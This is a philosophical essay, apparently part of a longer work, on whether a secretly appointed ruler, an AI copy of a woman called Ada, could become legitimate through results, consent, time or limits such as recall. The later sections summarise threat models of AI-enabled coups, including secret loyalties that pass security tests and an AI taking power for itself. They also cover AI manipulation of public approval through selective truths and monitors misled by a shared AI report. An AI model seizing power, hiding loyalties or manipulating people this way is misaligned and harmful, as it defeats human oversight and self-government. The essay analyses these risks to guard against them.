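Anthropic keeps the final say over how it trains and corrects Claude. It justifies this on the grounds that current laws and norms make it responsible for the model, not that it is especially wise. This is a better justification than the laboratory's, because it rests on a role that legislatures and courts can change. But Anthropic also wrote the rules and can rewrite them, and most of the people Claude affects had no say in them.

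### When built-in values coerce

When a developer builds values into an AI, the AI's users have to live with them. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine whether the public should choose these values instead of experts, and when an AI's values would coerce its users.

Some think coercion is usually a more pressing worry than authority. A self-driving car that refuses to go above a certain speed makes you travel slowly without ordering you to. If anyone is coercing you, it is whoever chose the car's values, much as an abusive partner can coerce you by controlling your bank account. On this view, if Ada's AI locked the fisherman's boat engine, Ada would be coercing him, rather than the AI.

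But an AI that refuses a request doesn't necessarily coerce anyone. Suppose your AI assistant won't buy meat. If you can easily use another assistant or go to the butcher yourself, it coerces you no more than a vegan supermarket does. If everyone has to shop through that assistant, by law or because shops no longer deal with anyone else, you aren't free to buy meat, and the developer may be coercing you.

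To show that this problem favours democratic choice, Steingrüber and Baum say, one would have to defend four claims:

- An AI's values can coerce its users.
- Such coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic procedure could justify it.
- Experts could not prevent it in some other way.

They find difficulties with each claim. Experts might justify the AI's values with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, for example, such as one that weights each moral view by how likely it is to be true. Suppose the experts think there is a 20% chance that eating meat is seriously wrong, with a value of −10, and an 80% chance that it is a harmless pleasure worth 1. The expected value is

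0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2,

so the assistant should refuse to buy it. A shopper who is certain that eating meat is harmless may reasonably wonder why the experts' probabilities should settle his dinner.

Democratic procedures have problems too. Somebody has to choose the voting rules before anyone can vote on them, and some people may reasonably reject those rules. The public might also agree on so little that the developer has to add further values, which would again risk coercion. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgment and public participation, with safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems that all have the same values.

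Ada's case is simpler than most of theirs. Her AI is in charge everywhere, so the fisherman can't take his business elsewhere.

### Many AIs or one president

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued in July 2026 for distributing advanced AI widely. One advantage of this is that people who can choose between AIs with different values depend less on any one developer. But if one company gave billions of people the same model, none of them would have chosen its values.

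People's choice of AI assistants might not last. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified for Musk's side, told the court that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big advantage and an increasing lead. Even a lasting choice would protect users better than bystanders. A fisherman could have ten excellent assistants to choose from and still lose his living if other people's assistants helped them empty the bay.

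In September 2026 Donald Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which means relying on one person. A president has a much better claim to power than Ada does, because voters choose him for an office that already exists, for a fixed term, and courts can overrule him. But Trump's remark relies on the president's strength and intelligence rather than on those limits, which would be just as useful if he were weak or foolish. An American election also doesn't authorise anyone to govern other countries. If the fisherman isn't American, he had no more say in choosing the president than in choosing Ada.

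## Whether good results can make up for a wrongful selection

When OpenAI's founders argued over who should control AGI, nobody had built it, so they had no results to judge. Suppose Ada's laboratory went ahead ten years ago. Since then, the fish have returned to the bay, several diseases have disappeared, and no rival AI has killed anyone. The fisherman still complains that a few strangers had no right to put her in charge, and his neighbour replies that it turned out well.

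### Four claims about a good outcome

The neighbour could mean any of four things:

1. The results make the selection right.
2. The results excuse it, so that it was wrong but nobody should blame the laboratory.
3. The results give Ada a right to go on ruling.
4. The results give other people a reason not to resist her.

Suppose a man forges his aunt's signature, takes over her savings and doubles them. The gain doesn't make the forgery right, since he would have done the same thing if he had lost everything. Any excuse has to come from something about him, such as an honest belief that she had asked him to sign, rather than from the rise in share prices. He also has no right to keep managing the money, because she can take back the account today. But if he is halfway through selling a flat for her and stopping him would lose her the buyer, she has a good reason to let him finish the sale.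 She can do that without accepting that the gain made the forgery right, excused him or gave him a right to continue.

The fisherman can do the same. If the AI runs the hospitals' electricity, an attack on Ada's copy might kill patients, so he may obey it and talk his son out of sabotage. He can still think the selection was wrong, the laboratory deserves blame and Ada should go. Locke describes a man in this position in Teaching American History's *Second Treatise Chapters 16-19*. A robber has taken his house, and he can't get justice. He has "nothing left but patience", but the robber has gained no title, and the man's son may take up the claim when he is able. Locke adds that people who resist a conqueror by force need a right that is worth the trouble of fighting for.

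Luck is also a problem for the first claim. Hume thought that the violent political changes under Henry VIII and Charles I turned out happily, but in *Of the Original Contract* he refuses to treat them as precedents, because luck sometimes produces exceptions to the rules of politics. The laboratory had to choose before it knew the results, so if anything made its choice right, it was what the staff had good reason to expect at the time.

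### Twenty per cent against five

Suppose the laboratory could either let governments and the public decide openly who should direct the AI or secretly appoint Ada that night. The open process would take two years. Careless rivals would catch up in that time, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone would be 20%. If the laboratory appointed Ada, the chance would be 5%. Assume that these invented figures are correct and that, if people survived, life would be equally good either way.

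An instrumentalist, who judges a right to rule only by its results, would appoint Ada. With eight billion people alive, expected deaths are 1.6 billion under the open process and 400 million if Ada is appointed. On this view, the secrecy matters only if it has bad effects, and the figures already include any such effects.

Someone else may think that imposing a ruler without any right to rule is a serious wrong, but one that enough lives could outweigh. Count a good future as 1 and a catastrophe as 0, and call the cost of the wrong *w*. The open process is then worth 0.80 and Ada's appointment is worth 0.95 − *w*. The choice flips when

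0.95 − *w* = 0.80, so *w* = 0.15.

To prefer the open process, this person must accept an extra 15 percentage points of risk that everybody dies. That is slightly less than the risk of dying in one round of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. People have taken worse odds to remove a ruler, but they were mostly risking only their own lives.

How much *w* matters depends largely on the kind of wrong it measures. If the wrong is the insult of not being asked, it happens once and looks small beside a future of thousands of years. If people suffer it every year they live under Ada, it grows in proportion to the length of that future. Republicans such as Pettit, who object to having a master at all, should count it the second way.

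A third person treats legitimacy as a constraint, so she won't trade it for small gains in safety. If appointing Ada would lower the risk only from 6% to 5%, she would refuse. But she may allow an exception for emergencies, and a 20% chance that everyone dies would very plausibly count as one.

Without conditions, such an exception would leave little of the rule. The danger should be grave and imminent, with no acceptable way to avoid it. The laboratory should take no more power than the danger requires, and its staff should afterwards answer for what they did. The figures of 20% and 5% show only that the danger is grave. Suppose the laboratory could also telephone a dozen governments that night and ask them to appoint a joint team, and that the chance of catastrophe under that team would be 8%. The instrumentalist would still choose Ada, because the risk would be three percentage points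 lower. The person who weighs legitimacy against risk would choose the joint team if *w* were above 0.03, assuming that the team's appointment wronged nobody. The person who treats legitimacy as a constraint would probably choose the team too, because an acceptable option would remove most of the danger.

Even then, as with the village fire, Ada gains no right to rule once the danger has passed. The exception therefore supports the neighbour's first claim but not the third.

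Kant would not allow the exception, at least when a people wants to remove its monarch. In *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, an English translation of his legal theory, he denies that a "Right of Necessity" could justify forcing a ruler from the throne. He thinks it is wrong to break a rule as an exception, but someone who does so may hate what he is doing and still accept the rule. Kant thinks it is much worse to make a principle of breaking the rule, because that rejects the rule itself. A laboratory that says "we were terrified, and we did wrong" would be admitting to an exception. If it instead says the wise may take power whenever they judge it best, it would be rejecting the rule, and Bea's supporters could use the same principle against Ada.

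### When the laboratory supplies the figures

So far the 5% has been assumed to be correct, but in practice it would be an estimate by the laboratory's staff. They picked Ada, admire her, and would become very important if she took charge. Suppose that, without noticing, they have estimated the risk of appointing her at half its true value and the risk of the open process at twice its true value. The true risk is then 10% for both, and even an instrumentalist has no reason to prefer her.

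Yudkowsky's October 2008 blog post *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* gives a reason to expect errors of this kind. He suggests that humans may have evolved to overthrow corrupt leaders in the sincere belief that they themselves are morally better and are acting for everyone's good, and then to be corrupted by power too. On this account, a rebel needs no secret plan to enrich himself, because ancestors who behaved this way had more descendants, whatever they believed about their motives. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, a person's feeling that it would be righteous to take power is poor evidence that doing so would help anyone else.

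Yudkowsky proposes the rule that nobody should cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He chose this perverse-sounding wording over a more natural ban on seizing power when it merely *seems* beneficial, because people would answer that in their own case the benefit is real. Ada's laboratory would give that answer.

A philosopher might object by stipulating that killing one person will certainly save five. Yudkowsky imagines replying that humans can't have the certainty the example requires, but he considers this a dodge because the world does sometimes force such choices on people. Every legal system, for example, in effect accepts that it will jail some innocent people to catch the guilty. He also allows that good ends could justify bad means, but he forbids humans to reason that way because he predicts awful results when they do. Since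 this reason appeals to results, an instrumentalist can accept it.

Suppose Ada's risk is 5% if the laboratory's judgment is sound and 40% if self-interest has distorted it. If the chance of distortion is *p*, her overall risk is 5% plus 35% × *p*, which reaches the open process's 20% when *p* is about 43%. Anyone who also gives weight to the wrong in how she was selected should reject her at a lower value of *p*.

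| Cost of the wrongful selection (*w*) | Chance of distorted judgment at which the open process becomes better |
|---|---|
| 0 (the instrumentalist) | 43% |
| 0.05 | 29% |
| 0.10 | 14% |
| 0.15 | 0% |

More laboratories make the problem worse. Suppose ten of them could each appoint a ruler in secret, and each has a 10% chance of badly underestimating the risk. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 65%. If the others see the danger and hold back, the laboratory that acts will be one that underestimated the risk.

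Yudkowsky exempts a well-designed AI from his rule. He thinks power corrupts humans because of a specific biological adaptation, which would not appear spontaneously in such an AI. Ada's copy is a harder case because it reproduces a human brain, presumably including whatever circuits make power corrupting. An AI built only from a description of her values might lack them. In either case, the people who decide to put her in charge are human, so the exemption doesn't cover them.

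The post presents no experiments. Its evolutionary story is a conjecture, and Yudkowsky mentions historical statistics about this kind of reasoning without giving any. The argument still works without the evolutionary story if people who seized power for the common good have usually been confident and often been wrong.

A rule against acting can also do harm, since obeying it would mean 1.2 billion more expected deaths if Ada's risk really is 5%. Yudkowsky accepts that cautious people will sometimes pass up an act that would have done more good than harm. That is sensible for bank robbery, where the occasional missed benefit is small and the rule prevents many bad robberies, but less clearly so when a single missed chance could end the human race. Supporters of an open process may also be biased. For example, a minister might recommend two years of talks partly because they would enjoy taking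 part.

The argument weakens the emergency exception more than the calculation. If the people who want power may also declare the emergency, the exception will be easiest to invoke in the cases where Yudkowsky expects their judgment to fail. Someone with nothing to gain from Ada's appointment, such as a foreign government or a rival's safety engineers, could at least check the 5%, but the laboratory gave up that check by keeping its plan secret.

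### Consent after the fact

A ruler who was wrongfully selected might still become a rightful one. Locke held that a usurper has no right to rule until the people are "both at liberty to consent, and have actually consented" to the power he took.

Locke's chapter on conquest fits Ada better than his account of usurpation, because he uses "usurper" for someone who takes what another person has a right to, and nobody had the right to direct the AI. He argues that a promise made at sword-point isn't binding, just as you don't lose the right to your purse by handing it to a robber who has a pistol at your chest. He also holds that a man who gets into your house peacefully and then keeps you out by force has in effect done the same as one who broke in. On that reasoning, once the AI would prevent people from undoing what the laboratory did, the laboratory can't defend itself by saying that it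 started quietly and threatened nobody.

The requirement that people be free to consent is demanding. If a conqueror forces a government on people, Locke thinks that even their descendants may throw it off until their rulers offer them one they willingly choose. He thought the Greek Christians, for example, could still justly cast off Turkish rule after living under it for a long time. For Locke, then, ten good years give Ada no title by themselves and can only make people more willing to grant her one.

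Consent of this kind would support the third claim but not the first. If the fisherman voted for Ada in a free election in the tenth year, she could have authority over him from then on, but he could still demand an apology for the first nine years. Similarly, a man who marries happily after his family tried to force the match could still demand an apology for their attempt to force it.

### Time and habit

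Hume thought hardly any government could meet Locke's condition. His best example was the English Revolution of 1688, which the supporters of consent admired. A majority of about seven hundred people changed the royal succession for nearly ten million. Hume didn't doubt that most of them accepted the change willingly, but nobody had given them a choice.

Hume thinks that rulers acquire their right mainly by lasting. In *Of the objects of allegiance*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he writes that "Time alone gives solidity to their right." People need some government, but they would never stop fighting if each backed whichever ruler seemed best for the public. They therefore settle on whoever has held power longest, much as they let people keep long-held possessions. Someone feels that a horse or a suit of clothes is his after a short while, but a century is scarcely enough to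 settle a new government.

Quiet obedience in the meantime is weak evidence of consent. Hume imagines a usurper who governs for ten or twelve years with troops so disciplined that nobody even murmurs against him. Hume thinks it would be absurd to say that people who secretly hate this ruler have consented to his rule. Ada has also ruled for ten years, about ninety fewer than Hume's timetable requires.

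Ada's defender can find a more helpful argument in the same section, where Hume says that present possession is enough if no form of government has been in place for long. Nobody has ever governed the whole world, so perhaps her claim is already complete. But the fisherman's country had an old government, and Ada's copy took over much of its work, so present possession would help her only in matters that no state had governed.

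Hume's argument also gives Ada no credit for being good. Except in cases of grievous tyranny, he excludes the public interest from the choice of ruler because people disagree about it. After a century, a mediocre ruler who had seized the AI would have as good a claim to rule as Ada would.

Hume's practical reason for leaving old usurpers in place is that changes of government bring "bloodshed and confusion". That was true when kings ruled with armies, but a transformative AI might make it false. If Ada's copy could hand power to an elected council in a weekend without disrupting hospitals and ports, much of the reason for keeping her in power would disappear.

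### Obeying a regime that began in revolution

Kant forbids revolution, but he holds that as soon as one succeeds and a new constitution is in place, people must obey it as good citizens despite its unlawful beginning. He makes no exception for tyranny, and says the people have a duty to bear even abuses they consider unbearable.

On this view the neighbour's fourth claim is too weak, because the fisherman has a duty to obey Ada and not just a reason to avoid trouble. Kant bases this duty on the need for a lawful order, so it would hold even if her results were poor. The revolution's success doesn't make it right, either. Kant thinks a deposed monarch who tries to regain the throne still has his rights, because the rebellion against him was unjust.

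The fisherman might then have to obey Ada while the government she displaced still had a right to return, and it is hard to see how he could respect both. Kant's view also seems to reward seizing power quickly, since anyone who succeeds can expect a duty of obedience to follow. Kant could answer that the seizure is still a serious crime, but that may not worry a person who expects to succeed.

Ada's rule might not qualify, because Kant is writing about a state with a constitution and public laws. A copy that decides case by case, without publishing any rules, may have ended the old legal order without creating a new one.

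### When circumstances change

Ada's rule might also change the world so much that undoing it would itself be unjust. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron developed a similar idea while thinking about the land that European settlers took from indigenous peoples in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, he describes it as the thesis that changes in circumstances may overtake a historic injustice. On this view, an arrangement that was unjust when someone imposed it may later be what justice requires.

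Suppose that forty years after Ada's appointment, two billion people live on farmland that only the AI's irrigation system keeps fertile. Most were born after the selection and had no part in it. If the fisherman demanded the world back exactly as it was, and got it, these people would starve. Justice might well require somebody to keep the system running.

It would not follow that Ada should be that person. The farmers need water, and an elected council could order the AI to supply it. If only Ada's copy could operate the system, that might be because the laboratory built it that way, just as a village might depend on one man's hose because he locked away all the others.

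The thesis has many critics. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron shows only that unjustly produced distributions of property may become just in limited circumstances. Extending that conclusion from property to the right to rule people requires a further argument, especially if Arneson is right that nobody has a basic right to power over others.

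*Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* distinguishes restitution, which gives victims back what the wrongdoer took, from reparation, which makes up for the wrong. New circumstances may defeat a Maori claim to the return of land without defeating the claim to reparation. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (2025) likewise defends the possibility of redress against Waldron's thesis. So even if nobody could restore the fisherman's old government without causing a disaster, the laboratory could still owe him something for the way it took over.

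The legal scholar Douglas Sanderson objects that Waldron treats wrongs against indigenous peoples as historic when they are also continuing today. Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson’s “Against Supercession”* (2011) reprints his summary of the argument. The same objection seems to apply to Ada, whose copy still makes decisions for the fisherman every morning. But it can't settle her case alone, because a defender of supersession will say that her rule stopped being wrong when circumstances changed. The critic still has to show that it is wrong now.

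### Government for the people

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from following people's collective preferences, from output legitimacy, which comes from serving their common interests. *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) matches input legitimacy with Abraham Lincoln's government "by the people" and output legitimacy with government "for the people". Ten years of healthy fish and healthy children seem to give Ada a great deal of output legitimacy.

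The term requires more than good results, however. In *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats*, a German paper on legitimacy beyond the nation state, Scharpf (2004) holds that in a nation state both kinds of argument rest on institutions that keep rulers directly or indirectly dependent on the people they rule. A minister who wants to stay in office has a reason to serve the public next year as well as this one. Ada depends on nobody, so no institution makes an eleventh good year likely, though her ten good years are evidence about her character.

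Scharpf also treats legitimacy as a relation rather than a fixed property of a government, and links it to whether people can be brought to refrain from disobedience or violent protest. That is close to the neighbour's fourth claim. Support that depends on results can also vanish quickly. Between September 2007 and the end of 2012, a period that included the financial crisis, the share of people who trusted the European Union fell from 57% to 33%. Trust is not the same as a right to rule, but the fall is a reason to be wary of deriving that right from results alone. If Ada's right rested only on results, she would presumably lose it if the fish disappeared again.

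### Approval that the ruler's own power produced

Locke, Hume and Scharpf all give some role to people's coming to accept a ruler. Suppose that after ten years, 90% of people worldwide say in a survey that Ada has a right to rule. Williams's critical theory principle, from *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), is a test for such approval. Under this principle, people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that same power produced their acceptance.

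The principle follows from a simpler one, that might does not make right. It rules out approval produced by indoctrination, which worried Simmons. The political philosopher Glen Newey, discussing Williams, warns that people's disposition to accept a regime may "simply be an artefact of power".

Williams also explains that a ruler owes people a justification when he tells them they ought to obey him. A bandit who only wants your money doesn't claim that you ought to hand it over. But if he tells you that it would be wrong to fight back, he is claiming more than the power to hurt you, and he owes you a reason. Ada's copy likewise owes the fisherman a reason when it tells him that he ought to respect its decisions. Keeping him safe would be part of an adequate reason, since Williams thinks that no state is legitimate unless it secures order and protection, but it may not be enough.

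Hume's account fares worst under this test. He says time works "gradually on the minds of men" until a ruler's authority seems just and reasonable to them. This often happens because they have grown up under that ruler and know nothing else. Locke does better because he already requires people to be free when they consent, though he was thinking of armed force rather than persuasion.

If applied too strictly, the principle would condemn every government, because states run the schools where most citizens learn to approve of their constitution. Williams admits that the hard part is deciding when power has "produced" acceptance in the sense that matters. Suppose the fisherman's neighbour approves of Ada because her medicine cured his daughter. Her rule led to the cure and so helped cause his approval, but the cure is also a good reason to approve, and he can see for himself that his daughter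 is well. It would be different if he approved because the AI that reads him the news had left out the villages where the medicine failed.

Ada's AI makes this second kind of approval much easier to produce. Earlier rulers had to work through editors, priests and teachers, who had their own opinions and sometimes revealed what they had been asked to do. An AI could speak to each person privately and learn which arguments persuade him. It might also be his only means of checking what it had told him. It could win his approval without lying, by choosing which true things to mention. Hume observed that a usurper prevents open communication so that his enemies never learn how many they are. An AI that carried everybody's messages could do the same without closing any newspapers.

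Approval that a ruler can manufacture is also useless as evidence that she rules well. Suppose a sceptic thinks Ada is equally likely to rule well or badly. If news is independent, there is a 90% chance that most people will approve of her if she rules well, and a 20% chance if she rules badly. Learning that most people approve should then make the sceptic about 82% confident that she rules well. But if the AI would give her a 90% chance of majority approval in either case, the sceptic should stay at 50%.

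We have supposed that Ada is honest, so her copy might refuse to influence anybody, but it would find this difficult. If a schoolgirl asks the AI whether Ada has a right to rule, any answer will influence the girl, and refusing to answer may too. People outside also couldn't tell an AI that had held back from one that had persuaded them very skilfully. Their approval would mean more if they had formed it from sources that the AI didn't run, and if they could have organised against Ada and seen her leave. To be sure that people's opinions of Ada weren't influenced by her power, the laboratory would have had to ask for them before she took charge.

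## Whether limits, recall and a return of power would make the rule legitimate

If the laboratory had asked people about Ada before she took charge, many might have agreed to let her stop a dangerous rival AI, but not to let her manage fisheries forever. They would probably also have wanted a way to remove her. Enough such conditions could turn Ada from a ruler into an office-holder, who uses power that other people created and can take back.

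### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic had an office like this for emergencies. When the senate decided that the city was in grave danger, it asked the consuls, the two chief magistrates, to name a dictator. According to Kalyvas's *Dictatorship*, he held absolute powers for as long as the crisis lasted, but never for more than six months. He was also limited by his task, so a dictator appointed to hold elections could not take up a military command if the senate objected.

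*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) treats the Roman dictatorship as the closest historical model for a powerful AI that lets people correct it. The classic example is Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. The fisherman would have a much weaker complaint if Ada's copy had stopped the rival AI in sixteen days and then asked the engineers to disconnect it.

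Historians disagree about how strict the limits were. According to Kalyvas, a dictatorship could suspend citizens' right of appeal and the veto of the tribunes, the officials who protected ordinary people. Others think both survived, and some doubt the six-month rule.

Kalyvas also stresses whom the dictatorship served. The Greek historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus described it as a weapon that the patricians, Rome's hereditary aristocracy, used against the poor, and he reported that senators spoke of a dictator who would cut off the diseased part of the city. The evidence is mixed, since in other accounts dictators sided with the commoners. But people who can declare an emergency will be tempted to do so when their own position is in danger. If a few rich fishing nations could appoint Ada, they might treat a fishermen's strike as an emergency.

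Machiavelli nevertheless admired the office. He thought a republic without a lawful way to act quickly would break its own laws when danger came, and that this was worse than giving someone a king's powers temporarily. That is a good argument for creating an emergency office for AI in advance, because otherwise the job goes to whichever laboratory acts first.

### Commissioned and sovereign dictators

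The German jurist Carl Schmitt drew a distinction that shows what Ada lacks. The distinction is still useful, though his own uses of it deserve suspicion because he sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial.

In *Dictatorship*, Schmitt (1926) defines a commissarial, or commissioned, dictator as someone whom an existing constitution appoints and who stays within its framework despite having exceptional powers. A sovereign dictator acts after the old legal order has gone, to bring about a new one. One of Schmitt's examples is the assembly that held unrestricted power in Germany from 1919 until it had enacted the Weimar Constitution. Another is a revolutionary party that seizes power in the name of the people's true will and promises to step aside once they can express it freely, but decides for itself when they can.

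Ada's copy is in the party's position if it means to rule "until humanity is ready" and also judges when that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* points out that a sovereign dictator can only claim to act in the people's name. He can't have formal authorisation, because the old constitution no longer gives the people a way to decide anything and the new one doesn't yet exist.

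A commissioned dictator also needs a job that can end. Docupedia's *Dictatorship* quotes Schmitt's 1921 remark that a dictatorship which does not aim to make itself redundant is "an arbitrary despotism". Ada could finish the job of stopping the rival laboratory's system, but the job of keeping the world safe would never end.

The line between the two kinds is easy to cross. In 82 BC, after Sulla had won a civil war, a special law made him dictator for an indefinite period. Caesar received a ten-year dictatorship in 46 BC and a lifelong one in 44 BC. Schmitt thinks these men shared only a title with the earlier dictators. Kalyvas is less willing to separate good dictatorships from bad ones, because he finds that they all rest on putting survival above every other value. Ada's commission would need to guard against that reasoning, since someone can always point to another danger.

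Schmitt doubted that law could do this. Nobody can foresee every emergency, so he thought the law could at most specify who decides that one exists. But a law can still set conditions for declaring an emergency and forbid some ways of dealing with it. Schmitt is right, though, that much depends on who decides. If only Ada may announce that the danger has passed, a clause requiring her to leave when it passes does little to constrain her.

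### What each limit answers

Six limits would bring Ada closer to a commissioned office. Each answers some of the earlier objections and leaves others standing.

| Limit | What it answers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow task | She no longer claims authority over subjects on which people judge better without her | Nobody asked the fisherman, even about this task |
| A fixed term | People born later do not inherit her rule | She can interfere at will until the last day |
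| Published reasons | She gives an account of herself, and people gain a record by which to judge her | People who reject her reasons can do nothing about it |
| Independent review | Something other than her own goodness restrains her | The reviewers need a right to decide too |
| Recall | She answers to the people she governs | A minority may want her gone and lose every vote |
| A duty to hand power back | An emergency no longer justifies what follows it | The duty is empty if nobody can enforce it |

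Recall probably adds more legitimacy than limits or a return of power, though much depends on who holds it. If only the laboratory can remove Ada, the laboratory ultimately rules. If the world's voters can remove her, a majority that leaves her in place has at least passed up a chance to refuse her. Without a recall vote, the fisherman had no way to refuse Ada's rule, so his staying under it could not count as consent. Even with one, he has not consented merely because his neighbours did nothing.

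A renewal vote would be better still, because Ada's office would lapse unless people voted to renew it. Under a recall rule, Ada stays if people are too busy or too divided to act.

The limits also have to come from someone other than Ada or the laboratory. A burglar who promises to leave by six, explains why he needs the silver and offers to go sooner if asked still has no right to be in the house. If the laboratory wrote all six limits into Ada's instructions, it would improve her rule a great deal but would not gain the right to appoint her. A treaty among governments could supply some of that right, at least for people whose governments can speak for them. A strict consent theorist would still require the fisherman's own consent.

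Even properly enacted limits can fail. Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution let the German president take emergency measures, but he had to inform the Reichstag, the national parliament, immediately and suspend them if it asked. The constitution also called for a law setting out the details, but Schmitt noted in 1926 that parliament had still not passed one. In 1923 a military commander used these powers to ban Saxony's state parliament from meeting. Governments under President Paul von Hindenburg later used them to bypass a divided Reichstag, and from 1933 the powers helped Hitler build his dictatorship. Ada's reviewers would need the power to meet even if she objected, and a place to do so that her AI didn't run.

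### Whether anyone could enforce the limits

Rost thinks the Roman arrangement worked because the dictator was not overwhelmingly stronger than everyone else, lived among people who expected him to give the power back, and would have suffered for keeping it. A dictator who refused to leave office would have needed soldiers willing to help him.

Advanced AI could supply that help. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group, or even one person, might seize power without much human support. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, so that military robots pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to an AI that is superhuman at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design. Ada's laboratory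 already has this last advantage.

They recommend that developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their AI systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several institutions. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. For Ada's office, this means the courts and police who might have to remove her should not depend on the AI she directs.

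A commenter on the study describes another danger, this one to whoever attempts the coup. That person must trust the AI to seize power on their behalf and can't easily use other people to control it, so a disloyal AI could take power for itself. Keeping other people in a position to say no would therefore protect Ada as well as the fisherman.

Secrecy is a separate problem, because companies use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else sees them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, warn that this could let power build up undetected. They propose tiered rules on which staff may use such systems, a board to supervise internal use, and advance disclosure to selected government agencies. Someone outside the laboratory might then have heard about Ada before the fisherman received his order. But the recommendations are addressed to the companies,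 and a laboratory that wanted to appoint a ruler in secret would have strong reason to ignore them.

A 2026 essay, *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, argues that legal limits would probably fail even if an artificial superintelligence (ASI) were perfectly obedient. In its example, the head of a programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, decides to keep control of the first such system. The system defeats any troops the president sends, and the programme head ignores any law Congress passes. Democracy would survive only if whoever controlled the AI allowed it to. The argument doesn't depend on who builds the system or how good they are, so it applies to Ada too.

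In the discussion below the essay, one commenter calls the claim overstated. Dozens of serious competitors are racing in rival countries, which looks more like a messy contest than a monopoly. Overwhelming American military strength did not produce stable government in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq, and nuclear weapons did not produce totalitarian rule. People inside an organisation have their own interests and may expose or sabotage an illegitimate seizure of power. If the AI amounts only to a large staff of geniuses in a data centre, it will still need energy and labour from the surrounding country.

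These replies are strongest for the early period, while the AI still needs people. They are weaker afterwards because an AI with enough machines, unlike a nuclear weapon, might be able to run a port and guard a prison. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to accelerate its own development. After that, a treaty limiting Ada would depend on her willingness to sign it.

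The essay allows for two ways out. One is for AI to progress slowly and spread so widely at each stage that no new system can overpower all the existing ones together. The essay describes this as difficult because the best systems need enormous computers and spreading those systems makes other dangers worse.

The other is an AI that protects democracy by refusing orders that would violate people's civil liberties. For Ada, engineers could build the AI to obey whoever holds her office, so that it stopped taking her orders at midnight on the last day of her term. This would enforce the limit more reliably than anything the Romans had. But it works only if nobody can reprogram the AI or talk it out of the rule, and then nobody can correct a mistake in the rule either. It could also make today's form of government permanent, when people might one day design a better one.

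### When the checks fail together

Suppose five reviewers watch Ada and any three can stop her. If each independently has a 10% chance of missing a serious abuse, the chance that at least three miss it, leaving too few to stop her, is under 1%. But if all five rely on the same AI-written report, and that report misleads them 10% of the time, that chance rises to 10%.

Rost argues that something like this would happen to government by superintelligence. He considers a system with authority over a limited field, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. Human institutions can suspend it and must renew its authority periodically, and it at least tries to do its job. He then sets six conditions, each of which he treats as necessary:

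- Legitimacy: the arrangement meets some defensible standard for a right to rule.
- Accountability: people can see what the system does, demand reasons and impose penalties.
- Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down.
- Non-domination: the governed can effectively contest its decisions.
- Subsidiarity: it acts only where more local institutions can't do the job.
- Resilience: the rest of government can carry on if it fails.

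In existing institutions, one check can often make up for another. A central bank's reasoning may be obscure, but its governor still has to answer questions from legislators, who can see the inflation figures and influence the next appointment. Rost's main finding is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together under a superintelligence, because all three require overseers who can judge what it is doing. The other three conditions face separate difficulties.

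Rost concludes that four of the six conditions fail for structural reasons. He thinks that better institutions might repair subsidiarity and resilience, but that legitimacy and non-domination would need new theory. He also raises the objection that a framework taken from democratic thought was bound to condemn such a system, and replies that it gives varied results for courts, central banks and the European Union. Those results show that the framework can distinguish between ordinary institutions, but they are weaker evidence that a system this extreme could have passed.

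Ada's one advantage over the system Rost describes is that she thinks like a human being. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't yet see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Only the second kind makes the failure of legitimacy structural, and Ada's own reasoning should not be of that kind. But she has to rely on the AI's advice. If she can't follow the reasoning behind it either, her published reasons will often amount to "the AI recommended this", and the public will be no better able to check her.

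A narrow task may also expand. Rost expects legislatures to hand over more work because the system does it well, and expects crises and vague boundaries to take it beyond its mandate. Ada might start with fish stocks, move on to the shipping that disturbs them, and end up setting fuel taxes.

Objections that only make her think again would not stop this. National parliaments in the European Union can force the European Commission to review a proposed law if enough of them object, but the Commission may then keep the proposal. When twelve parliaments objected to a proposal in 2012, the Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the member governments did not support the proposal.

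Rost suggests using several AI systems that check one another, and limiting them to fields where people can judge the results. That would suit Ada's vaccination campaigns, since anyone can count the sick, but not the question of whether a family's claim to a bay outweighs the interests of people not yet born.

### Whether a mandate passes to a copy

Suppose a treaty does create the office, and a world election gives Ada, who is fifty and sleeps eight hours a night, a five-year term. The election would still leave open whether her copy may do the job.

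A minister can't send her identical twin to cabinet meetings. The copy is closer to Ada than a twin would be, because it remembers the campaign and every promise she made. But that likeness is a merit, and Ada's own merits did not give her a right to rule. The copy's authority seems to depend on what the voters authorised. If the ballot described a copy, the speed at which it would run and the way to remove it, then the copy has the mandate, but if the ballot named only Ada, the copy is at most her adviser.

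Otherwise, the woman and her copy would both be claimants as soon as the scan finished, and both would remember winning the election. A week later, she might visit the coast and decide to reopen the bay, while the copy still wanted it closed.

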